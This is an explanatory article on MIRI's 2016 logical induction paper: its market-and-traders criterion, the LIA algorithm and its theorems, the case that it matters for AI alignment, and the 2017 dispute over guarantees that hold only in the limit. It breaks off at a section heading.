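# MIRI's logical induction paper and the dispute over its importance for AI alignment

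## What logical induction is and what the paper proves

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and for revising those probabilities as more proofs come in. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced it in September 2016: Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. *Logical Induction* (2016) states a single condition that such probabilities should meet, proves that a computer program can meet it, and derives many desirable properties from it. The theorems are not in dispute, but people disagree about how much they matter for alignment, and that disagreement depends on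 exactly what the theorems guarantee.

### Doubt about facts that thinking alone could settle

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. The 87,653rd digit of pi is fixed and a computer can find it, but a person who has not done the calculation can reasonably assign a probability of about 10% to its being a 7. That person could reduce the uncertainty by calculating more, but not by running an experiment.

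Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, uses this digit to show why. One law of probability is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1+1=2. A reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument requires a probability of zero, so 10% is ruled out in both cases.

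Probabilities that obey all the rules are called *coherent*. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, an explainer for mathematicians, that a coherent reasoner can be unsure only about sentences that the axioms leave open, since every theorem holds in every structure that satisfies the axioms. Yet mathematicians make sensible guesses all the time about statements that can be proved or disproved. Before trying any divisors, they put the chance that a large number N is prime at about 1 in ln N, or 1 in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰.

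I. J. Good recognised this difficulty in 1950. Later writers, including Ian Hacking, proposed letting a reasoner ignore an implication until someone proves it, but this doesn't settle which probability to assign in the meantime.

The MIRI group started from the Dutch book argument, the standard defence of coherence. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss to whoever accepts them, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's probabilities should never permit one. But a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the reasoner does not know can build a Dutch book, so only a reasoner who knows every theorem is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues still use bets to test the reasoner, but they require the bets to come from a program with limited time, and they tolerate losses that do not grow without limit.

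### Markets, traders and exploitation

The formal set-up runs in days, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and has a handful of parts.

A *deductive process* is a slow procedure that releases more proved sentences each day. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

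A *market* is a computable sequence of daily price lists. On day n it gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a 75% probability that φ is true.

A *trader* is a strategy that each day buys and sells shares in sentences, in amounts that vary continuously with the prices. It need not estimate which sentences are true. For example, one trader in the paper compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, each in an amount equal to the price gap. If φ costs 50 cents and "not not φ" costs 60, the trader buys a tenth of a share for 5 cents, sells a tenth of a share for 6 cents, and keeps 1 cent whether φ is true or false. A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time that grows at most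 polynomially in n, such as n² but not 2ⁿ.

It remains to say what winning is, and here the paper has to be careful, because many shares never pay out. Call an assignment of true or false to every sentence a *world*. On day n a world is plausible if it respects the ordinary meaning of "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Each plausible world puts a value on the trader's cash and shares to date. Collect all these values, over all days and all plausible worlds:

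{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

Here Tᵢ is the trade on day i, including the cash exchanged. The trader *exploits* the market if this set is bounded below but not above, meaning that the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not.

A trader can exploit a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day by buying one share daily. If the deductive process first releases "1+1=2" on day 10, then through day 9 the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds, and in those the trader is down by up to $4.50. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's profit is 50 cents per share, or $5 on day 10, $50 on day 100 and $500 on day 1,000. This counts as exploitation because the trader's losses never exceed $4.50 while its profit grows without limit.

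A trader can also exploit a market without ever owning a share that pays out. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. The shares never pay out, because neither sentence is ever proved. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

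### The criterion and the main theorem

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is a *logical inductor*. Yuan describes the criterion as a weak "no Dutch book" condition, in which an efficient bookmaker cannot win arbitrarily large sums without taking on arbitrarily large risks.

The main theorem (3.6.1) is that for every deductive process there is a computable market that meets the criterion. This is not obvious, because one program has to set prices that none of the infinitely many efficiently computable traders can exploit, even though each trader can react to the current day's prices.

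### How the algorithm sets its prices

The paper proves the theorem by building such a program, which it names LIA. The proof depends on the requirement that trades vary continuously with prices. For example, a sentence χ could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, so that buyers profit below 50 cents and sellers profit at 50 cents or more. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. If its trades have to vary continuously, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells. Continuity in effect means that traders see prices only to finite precision.

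LIA has three subroutines.

**MarketMaker** takes a single trader's strategy for day n and looks for prices at which that strategy cannot gain. Start from any list of prices for the sentences the strategy mentions. Raise the price of each sentence by the amount the trader would buy at those prices, lower it by the amount the trader would sell, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. This adjustment is a continuous map from a box of possible prices into the same box, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some price list comes out of it unchanged. At that list, if the trader still wants to buy a sentence, its price must already be $1, since otherwise the adjustment would have pushed it higher. If the trader still wants to sell, the price must already be zero. Neither trade can make money in any world. (In a comment under Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham gives a simpler account in which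 the trader places no bets at all at these prices. The lemma in the paper leaves room for these harmless ones.)

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so MarketMaker searches through rational price lists one by one until it finds a list at which the trade on day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. It can check each list because the trade involves only finitely many sentences. The daily limits are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so the trader's total gain always stays below $1.

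**Budgeter** caps a trader's losses at a budget of b dollars by scaling down any trade that could take the trader's running total below −b in some plausible world. If a trader with a $5 budget is already $4 down in some plausible world, and today's trade could lose it another $3 there, Budgeter scales the trade to a third of its size. It doesn't change the trades of a trader whose losses would never reach b dollars. Every exploiting trader's losses are bounded, so a large enough budget leaves its trades unchanged.

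**TradingFirm** combines all efficiently computable traders into one. It goes through every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit, and any program that fails to produce a valid strategy within its limit makes no trade that day. The kth trader joins on day k. For each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the firm includes a copy of each trader with weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm can never be more than $2 down. If any efficiently computable trader exploits the market, one of its copies makes unbounded gains. The firm receives a fixed fraction of those gains and loses at most $2 on the other copies, so it exploits the market too.

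Each day in LIA, TradingFirm produces its combined strategy and MarketMaker sets that day's prices to counter it. The firm ends up with less than $1, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficiently computable trader does. The firm is far too slow to count as efficiently computable, but the theorem only requires it to be computable.

### Three results and the traders behind them

The further theorems hold for every logical inductor, and most of the proofs show that a particular trader would get rich if the prices lacked the stated property.

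*Convergence* means that the price of each sentence settles to a limit. If some price instead dropped below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one and make at least 20 cents each cycle. In the full proof, the trader also phases its orders in gradually, so that its trades vary continuously with prices, and never holds more than one share. Without that cap, it might buy 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, and take on unbounded risk.

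*Coherence in the limit* means that these final prices obey all the laws of probability and logic. Theorems have a final price of 1 and refutable sentences a final price of 0, and if two sentences exclude each other, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices. If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof to appear and then buy a share every day, making a sure 10 cents on each. If φ and ψ excluded each other and settled at 30 cents each while "φ or ψ" settled at 70, a trader could sell "φ or ψ", buy φ and ψ, and keep 10 cents a day, since the payouts cancel in every plausible world.

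A logical inductor's prices need not be coherent on any given day, though this is commonly misread to mean that they always are. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market whose prices on day 17 do not yet reflect how "and" works for two particular sentences, so that "φ and ψ" is priced at 12 cents but ψ alone at 1 cent. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if every price on day 23 is set to zero, because a market can lose only a finite amount of money over finitely many bad days. A weaker guarantee holds for prices before the limit. If an efficient program can list groups of sentences with exactly one true sentence in each group, then the sum of the prices in the nth group on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

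One part of coherence in the limit is easy to achieve. A program that prices every sentence at 0, and moves a sentence to 1 once it finds a proof, eventually gets every theorem right. The interesting result is *provability induction*, which concerns sentences that may not be proved until much later. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be a sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long their proofs. Then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth theorem on day n, tends to 1.

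The paper gives the example of a program, prg, that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs. For any particular n, one can prove "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program, but the running time grows enormously with n, while writing the sentence down takes almost no time. Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n fell below 95 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share, wait for the deductive process to run prg on that input, collect $1, and repeat with the next sentence priced below 95 cents. It would never hold more than one share at a time, and it would gain at least 5 cents infinitely often. So from some day on, the market gives each new sentence a probability above 95% long before the calculation finishes, though the theorem gives no bound on when that day comes. The same holds for 99% or any other threshold short of certainty.

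In his slides presenting the work in August 2016, Critch compared this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan. Hardy could check Ramanujan's unproved formulas only slowly, but after enough of them had held up, he had grounds to trust the next one before checking it.

For digits of pi too remote to compute in time, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents, provided that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subset of those digits where 7s are more or less common than one in ten. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader who kept buying on digit after digit would gain an average of 2 cents a share. Other theorems concern what a logical inductor's prices imply about its own present and future prices.

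### The authors' scorecard

Before stating their criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that they or earlier writers wanted from a good reasoner under logical uncertainty. They judge that logical induction has 12 of them.

| | Desideratum | In plain words | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can compute the probabilities | Met |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | The final probabilities obey logic and probability theory | Met |
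| 3 | Approximate coherence | The probabilities come close to obeying them along the way | Met |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Without better information, probabilities follow the rate at which similar claims are true | Met |
| 5 | Calibration | Of the claims at 80%, about 80% are true | Met |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No certainty without a proof or a refutation | Met |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Some probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Met |
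| 8 | Universal inductivity | Given enough time, predictions rival those of an ideal predictor of data | Met |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly follow Bayes' theorem | Met |
| 10 | Self-knowledge | A reasoner who knows something knows that she knows it | Met |
| 11 | Self-trust | A reasoner expects her later beliefs to be more accurate | Met |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | No Dutch book in practice | Met |
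| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Belief in a true general law approaches certainty as the examples cover all cases | Not met |
| 14 | Efficiency | The algorithm is fast enough to use | Not met |
| 15 | Decision rationality | Effort goes to the claims that matter for a decision | Not met |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would follow from a falsehood | Unclear |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | Known facts can support a newly invented theory | Unclear |

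Of the twelve successes in the table, Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors to meet only numbers 1 and 12. Numbers 2 to 11 follow as theorems. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what it means to reason well about logical facts. The Dutch book argument supports ordinary probability theory in a similar way, by deriving many rules from one.

The failure on number 13 is unavoidable because no method can satisfy 1, 2 and 13 together. For example, a logical inductor comes to expect that the program prg will output 0, 1 or 2 on each new input. But the general claim that prg *always* outputs one of these has no proof, so non-dogmatism keeps the claim's final price below $1.

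The algorithm as it stands fails numbers 14 and 15. LIA finds its prices by brute-force search, and Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". There is also no way to direct its computing time to sentences that bear on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

Number 16 is about reasoning from false premises, and the paper's example is Fermat's last theorem. In 1993, a mathematician who was asked what would follow if the theorem were false would have mentioned a certain kind of elliptic curve. After the theorem was proved, any answer was logically valid, because a contradiction implies everything. A logical inductor probably has reasonable conditional probabilities before a proof arrives, but the researchers found no theorem that guarantees this. On the use of old evidence, logical inductors keep finding new patterns in data they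 already have, but they "invent" theories only by running through every efficient pattern-detecting program in turn.

"Logical Induction" concedes that even among the 12 successes, there is ample room for disagreement about how well the algorithm does on a desideratum that it meets only in the limit, or with errors that shrink slowly.

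## The case that the result matters for alignment

Logical inductors are too slow to use, so the argument that they matter for alignment is that a theory of good reasoning can help people design AI systems. MIRI made this argument in 2016 and 2017, and later researchers have taken up parts of the theory.

### How MIRI described the result

In *New paper*, MIRI's September 2016 announcement, Soares described the algorithm as "theoretical rather than practical". He saw a good chance that it would open up questions in decision theory, game theory and the study of self-reference, and he was "cautiously optimistic" about problems related to alignment.

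On its fundraiser page, MIRI (2016) listed the paper among three "major developments" of the previous three weeks, alongside a $500,000 grant and the launch of an AI research centre at UC Berkeley. In a second fundraising appeal, on the Effective Altruism Forum, MIRI called the result a "promising step" towards a "fully naturalized AIXI", a very ambitious goal that Soares had set for 2020. AIXI is an idealised agent that stands outside the world it acts on, and a naturalized version would be part of that world.

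Soares was more measured in MIRI's public question-and-answer session that October. He credited the work with "serious progress on two (maybe three) of the big open problems" he had named a year earlier, but wrote that "it isn't that big a result". He described it as only one step on a path and "not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level".

The strongest wording came after the fundraiser, in MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), which calls logical induction "possibly our most significant technical result to date". In January 2017, Critch (2017) listed it among the highlights of two years of *agent foundations*, MIRI's mathematical research programme on idealised reasoning and decision-making. None of the MIRI statements quoted here uses the word "flagship".

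### From logical uncertainty to alignment

The argument has three premises:

1. An advanced AI system will have to act on conclusions that it has not had time to check, including conclusions about other programs and about itself.
2. People cannot analyse or trust such reasoning without a theory of what it means to do it well.
3. Logical induction supplies a standard for doing it well, as the Dutch book argument does for ordinary probability.

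Few people would deny that advanced AI systems will reason under logical uncertainty, because any program must do so if it has to act before working out every consequence of its data.

The need for a theory is more open to dispute. In his August 2016 slides, Critch proposes reasoning about a highly capable AI system before it exists by assuming that it will be "good at stuff". A system that is good at choosing actions will roughly obey rational choice theory, and one that is good at learning from evidence will roughly obey probability theory. For a system that is good at using limited computing time, the slide has question marks in place of a theory.

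Garrabrant and colleagues also argue that although practical systems will use shortcuts, designers will find it easier to make those systems reliable if they can relate each shortcut to an ideal method that is known to behave well. They give the example of auto-encoding variational Bayes, a machine learning technique that researchers can understand as an approximation to Bayesian inference. MIRI went further in its fundraising appeal, arguing that designs people could align are a small fraction of all possible designs, and that developers are unlikely to find one without a principled understanding of how their systems reason. This is a judgement about how AI will develop, and the paper's theorems provide no evidence for or against it.

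Soares's announcement gives one example closer to alignment. Suppose an AI system tries to learn what a person wants by watching her play chess, and she makes an unforced losing move. If the system models her as a perfect reasoner, it has to conclude that she wanted to lose. If it models her as a reasoner who does not see all the consequences of what she knows, it can allow for a mistake. Soares suggested that logical induction might provide such a model.

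As for the standard itself, Critch set the new theory beside two older ones in a table, given here in slightly plainer words:

| Field | Ideal agent | Simple conditions that suffice | Why the ideal is desirable | What shows it is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational choice theory | Maximiser of expected utility | Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms | Dutch book arguments, compelling axioms | AIXI, planning programs |
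| Probability theory | Bayesian updater | Axioms of probability | Dutch book arguments, compelling axioms | Solomonoff induction |
| Logical uncertainty | Logical inductor | ??? | Dutch book arguments, past desiderata | LIA |

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts data by weighting every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No computer can run it, but its basic method of consulting many experts and giving more weight to the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical induction will have a similar influence. In their method, the experts are traders, who don't have to make predictions.

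The question marks in the bottom row show where the parallel is incomplete. A few short axioms characterize the Bayesian updater, whereas the logical induction criterion refers to every efficiently computable trader. Critch listed the search for simpler conditions as future work. His August slides proposed using logical inductors to "pose and solve new problems in AI alignment", but his slides for a later talk proposed using them only to ask new questions about it.

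### Prices for sentences about prices

The argument that the result matters for alignment rests mostly on two groups of theorems, because they concern a reasoner that thinks about itself. The *introspection* theorem covers a logical inductor's beliefs about its current prices. Suppose φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and for each day n there is a claim that "the price of φₙ on day n is between 60 and 70 cents". The price of that claim approaches $1 on days when it is true by at least a small margin and zero on days when it is false by at least a small margin, and the margin shrinks to zero over time.

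Self-reference is the hard case. For each day n, a standard construction of Kurt Gödel's yields a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. A confident price is therefore wrong, because the sentence is false if its price is 99 cents and true if its price is 1 cent.

The *paradox resistance* theorem states that the price of χₙ on day n tends to 80 cents. If the price were below 79 cents infinitely often, χₙ would be true on each of those days, so a trader could buy a share, wait for the deductive process to work out the day's price, and collect $1, gaining more than 21 cents. If the price were above 81 cents infinitely often, χₙ would be false on those days, so a trader could sell shares in it and keep the money.

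These strategies stop working very close to 80 cents, because traders' orders have to vary continuously with prices. The price ends up slightly above or below the threshold, and no efficient method can profit from guessing which. If χₙ turned out true 90% of the time, a trader could buy a share every day at about 80 cents and gain 10 cents on average. So the price has to look, to an efficient trader, about 80% likely to fall just below the threshold and 20% likely to fall at or just above it.

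Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks what probability you assign to the claim "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%." If you grow confident that the claim is true, your confidence should fall, and if you grow doubtful, it should rise, until your probability hovers around 80%.

### Trust in later beliefs

A system that runs for a long time has to rely on conclusions it will reach later, perhaps after its designers or the system itself have changed its code. In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein discuss this problem as Vingean reflection, which means reasoning about an agent more capable than oneself without being able to predict its exact conclusions.

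Löb's theorem was an obstacle for proof-based approaches here. An agent that accepts only what it can prove in Peano arithmetic may want to hand over to a successor that reasons in the same way. It would then like to prove, for every sentence φ, that if φ is provable, then φ is true. The theorem, which *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) sets out for mathematicians, shows that Peano arithmetic can prove this for a given φ only if it can already prove φ. An agent that could prove it for every φ could therefore prove everything, including false sentences. If φ is a contradiction, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

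The problem extends beyond arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief that much of game theory and computer science relies on become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid this inconsistency.

Logical induction replaces proof with high probability. One theorem is that a logical inductor's price for the sentence φₙ on day n approximately equals its expectation, that same day, of the price on a later day. For instance, if it prices φₙ at 10 cents, it may put a 10% chance on a later price near $1 and a 90% chance on one near zero, but it cannot keep expecting the price to rise on average.

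The *self-trust* theorem (4.12.4) adds that, roughly,

E_now( φ | P_later(φ) > p ) ≳ p

Given that it will later assign φ a probability above p, the reasoner now assigns φ a probability of at least about p. If p is 95%, that conditional probability is at least about 95%, even if φ looks unlikely today.

The exact statement replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a ramp. Write R for a quantity that is 0 if the later price is at most p, rises in a straight line as the price goes from p to p + δ, and stays at 1 beyond that. Write 1(φ) for a quantity that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

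E_now( 1(φ) × R ) ≳ p × E_now( R )

Dividing both sides by E_now(R) gives the rough version. This works only if E_now(R) does not shrink towards zero, because otherwise the small error that "≳" allows could outweigh the other terms.

The theorem would be false if its condition were sharp. Suppose φ is true exactly when its own later price is below 50 cents. If that price is 50 cents or more, φ is certainly false, so a logical inductor, conditioning on such a price, correctly gives φ a probability of 0%, not 50%. But if the condition is only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives φ a probability of about 50%. The reasoner trusts its later self in general but still expects to do better than it on paradoxes.

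MIRI's annual review listed progress on Vingean reflection among the year's surprises. MIRI's researchers had seen no major advance on the problem since late 2012 and had planned to give it less attention. Logical induction then proved "surprisingly useful" for several *tiling* problems, which concern whether an agent can approve successors that reason as it does.

The theorem is narrower than that motivation, however. It relates a market's prices on one day to its prices on a later day, while the algorithm stays the same. A system that rewrites its own code becomes a different algorithm, so trusting the new algorithm takes a further argument. The theorem also concerns only beliefs, and a successor with accurate beliefs could still have different goals.

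### What remains of Gödel's limits

Logical induction does not escape incompleteness. Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove, and a logical inductor gets its proofs from a deductive process that is subject to those limits. The inductor adds probabilities for statements that the process has not proved or disproved.

A logical inductor becomes confident that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length, but never becomes certain that it has none at all. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "there is no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1 as n increases. The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1, because the axioms can refute neither that claim nor its negation.

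By itself the result about bounded proofs is unimpressive, as Garrabrant and colleagues say, because a program could get it by assuming every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. Such a program would keep treating inconsistent theories as consistent for a very long time. A logical inductor does better. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories one after another, the inductor's price for "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n tends to $1, even if the shortest contradictions are enormously long.

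The same holds for Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. If a program runs forever but the axioms cannot prove it, the price of "it halts" does not tend to zero, although the price of "it halts within f(n) steps" does for any computable f.

### Later theory

Among later papers, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops logical induction most fully, extending it from beliefs to decisions. It considers an agent that faces a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. From logical induction it takes the idea of judging a reasoner against all efficiently computable rivals, which here are hypotheses that each recommend an option and promise a reward.

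The agent also estimates its own reward in each round, and its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the action it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

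One of their examples resembles the paradoxical sentences above. Option A pays 0.5 for certain. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts and chose the better option would contradict itself, because knowing that it will choose A makes B worth more. Under the two conditions, a hypothesis that recommends B and predicts a payoff of 1 is off by a full point in every test, because B pays 0 when the agent follows the recommendation. A hypothesis that recommends A and predicts 0.5 is always correct. The agent therefore learns to choose A almost all the time and to expect 0.5.

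Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always guarantees a minimum reward, such an agent learns to obtain at least that much on average, which also protects it from Dutch books in the limit. They also prove a "folk theorem" that play between two such agents can converge to any pattern that gives each at least what it could secure alone, including cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. This partly achieves what Critch hoped for in 2016, a game theory for players who are not logically omniscient. But the agents consider only the reward in the current round, so the theory does not cover long-term plans.

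Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, takes less from the logical induction paper. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It may answer at random when a definite answer would create a paradox. Kusum uses the ramp described above to prove that a Solomonoff-style predictor with such an oracle is calibrated on every sequence of bits. For example, if it makes enough predictions between 60% and 70%, the weighted share that come true ends up arbitrarily close to that range. Garrabrant and colleagues proved this kind of convergence for logical inductors only when feedback arrives soon enough. Kusum's predictor receives each outcome before it makes the next prediction, but unlike LIA, it needs an oracle that no ordinary program can supply.

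Other authors have recommended logical induction without extending it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Critch co-wrote, suggests improving it as a route to a theory of bounded rationality. Levine sees a use for logical induction when AI agents can read one another's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program may have to act before it finds any proof, and logical induction gives it a precise way to set and revise its confidence in the meantime.

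## Whether guarantees that hold only in the long run are strong enough

The theorems about logical inductors guarantee good behavior eventually, but don't specify when. In 2017 the blogger nostalgebraist argued in an essay that this makes the logical induction criterion too weak to pick out good reasoners. Tarn Fletcher linked to the essay on a forum for agent foundations research, and the resulting thread, *Some Criticisms of the Logical Induction Paper* (2017), contains most of the arguments on both sides. Nostalgebraist accepted that the theorems follow from their premises but objected to the definitions.

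### No date by which the market has learned everything

The objection starts from the definition of exploitation, which depends only on whether a trader's gains are bounded. A trader does not exploit the market under this definition, whether the market stops the trader's profits on day 10 or day 10¹⁰⁰.

As a result, the guarantees are *pointwise*, not *uniform*. Let eₖ(n) be a market's error on day n on the kth pattern it ought to learn.

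- Pointwise convergence: for every ε > 0 and every k, there is a day N such that eₖ(n) < ε from day N on.
- Uniform convergence: for every ε > 0, there is a day N such that eₖ(n) < ε from day N on, for every k at once.

A market that learns pattern k on day k converges pointwise, since it eventually learns every pattern. But by day 1,000 it has learned only a thousand patterns, and the ones that matter to its user may be among the infinitely many it has not yet learned.

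Provability induction, the theorem about sequences of theorems with long proofs, guarantees that for each sequence an efficient program can generate, there is a day after which the market prices each new member above 95 cents. No single day works for every sequence, because on any day N the market still prices some theorems below 95 cents, and some efficient program lists one of them in Nth place.

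The essay traced the problem to how LIA combines traders. The kth trader joins on day k, so by any particular day only finitely many traders have affected prices. Someone who learns that a market is a logical inductor therefore learns nothing about how it compares with a given trader on a given day.

One example in the thread is finding a root of an equation. Newton's method repeatedly improves a guess. For x² = 2, starting from 1, it is within about 0.000002 of the answer after three steps. Another method is to list all the rational numbers in an arbitrary order and try one per step. This also eventually gets as close as anyone likes, but nostalgebraist described it as "just trolling you", because it meets the formal definition of convergence without the property that makes convergence useful.

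In the second case, someone changes LIA so that it stops adding traders after trader number 3↑↑↑3, a number far too large to write out in ordinary notation. The proofs of the paper's theorems no longer work, because they need LIA to include every efficiently computable trader. Yet the prices stay the same for the first 3↑↑↑3 days, so nobody would ever see a difference.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who had generalised logical induction to forecasting, replied that a shortened list still protects the market against every trader on it. The essay's author answered that such a market keeps only finitely many of infinitely many guarantees, and that the paper gives no way to tell which. Kosoy still thought less was lost than it seems, because provability induction needs only one trader for each sequence of theorems and each margin of error. If that trader is on the list, the market still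 learns the sequence to within that margin.

Kosoy also defended asymptotic results in general, which are normal in theoretical computer science. In Kosoy's view, the logical induction result is an existence proof, showing that some algorithm can meet a demanding set of conditions. That was far from obvious beforehand, whereas it is obvious that a list of all rational numbers will come close to a root. Kosoy compared the result with the basic theorem of statistical learning, which gives the conditions under which a learner can safely choose the rule that makes the fewest errors on its training examples. Finding that rule is computationally intractable for neural networks, but gradient descent takes much less computation and works well in practice. Kosoy expected logical induction to have efficient analogues too, for some large natural class of problems, though nobody had found them.

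The comparison supports Kosoy's point that a theorem about an impractical method can come before a practical one. But it also supports the essay, because the learning theorem has a rate. One can calculate how many examples suffice for a given accuracy from the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class of rules is, and the same number works for every rule in the class. Another of Kosoy's examples, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's classic paper on how Bayesian forecasters with different starting beliefs come to agree, is a closer parallel because it does not analyse convergence rates either.

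### Bounding how much a trader can win

Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, agreed that the criterion is pointwise but argued that nobody could reasonably ask for more. Under a uniform guarantee, there would be some day after which no trader could increase its wealth by more than, say, 1%. No market can meet this standard, because a trader can have hard facts built into its program. For example, three consecutive digits of pi may be too remote for the market to compute in time. There are 1,000 possibilities, and with no reason to favour any of them, the market prices each at about a tenth of a cent. A trader whose program contains the right answer multiplies its money a thousandfold. Longer blocks allow larger gains, and there are always more remote blocks that the market has not yet computed.

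Eisenstat added that a single efficiently computable trader can check prices for coherence across a growing set of sentences, search for proofs in several ways and bet on many statistical patterns. Once the market has stopped that trader from profiting, it has fixed all the pricing errors those strategies exploit, so doing well against even finitely many traders is a substantial achievement.

A market can limit each trader's total winnings. Learning theorists call the analogous result a *mistake bound*, which limits how many errors a learner makes but not when it makes them. Eisenstat pointed out that LIA already has such a bound, although the paper does not state it explicitly.

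The weights in TradingFirm, the part of LIA that combines the traders, give the figure. Suppose the kth trader, counting only its trades from day k on, never loses as much as b dollars. The copies of it with budgets of b dollars or more then trade exactly as it does, and their combined weight is 2¹⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. If the trader gains G dollars, the firm receives G × 2¹⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ from those copies and loses at most $2 on everything else. LIA keeps the firm's total below $1, so

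G × 2¹⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ − 2 < 1, and therefore G < 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁻¹.

For example, the trader behind provability induction never holds more than one share, so it never loses a full dollar and b = 1. If it is 10th on the list, it can win at most $3,072, so it can make at most 61,440 purchases if each earns at least 5 cents. If it is 100th, the limit on its winnings is about 4 × 10³⁰ dollars. Neither limit bounds the number of days this takes, because the trader may wait a very long time for each proof.

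Kosoy gave a general version of the bound for forecasting. It is inversely proportional to a trader's starting weight, so a trader with half the weight can win up to twice as much. This matches ordinary Bayesian inference, where a hypothesis that starts with a low probability takes longer to prevail. Kosoy argued that no learner can avoid some delay of this kind, since two hypotheses may make the same predictions until a late date, and no learner can tell them apart before then.

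The essay's author, nostalgebraist, was not persuaded, and replied to Eisenstat from the forum account IAFF User 240 that the difficulty of getting uniform results was "a failure of the framework". Nostalgebraist argued that the paper had introduced both efficiently computable traders and the aim of not being exploitable by them, so readers were free to question both. If the framework yields only a weak result and puts the obvious stronger one out of reach, nostalgebraist suggested, it might describe the problem at the wrong level of detail.

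Eisenstat's argument about built-in facts shows that no market can be expected to achieve the obvious stronger result, but not that the existing criterion is strong enough. The mistake bound partly fills the gap, but it depends on each trader's place on the list, which the criterion does not specify.

### The order of the traders

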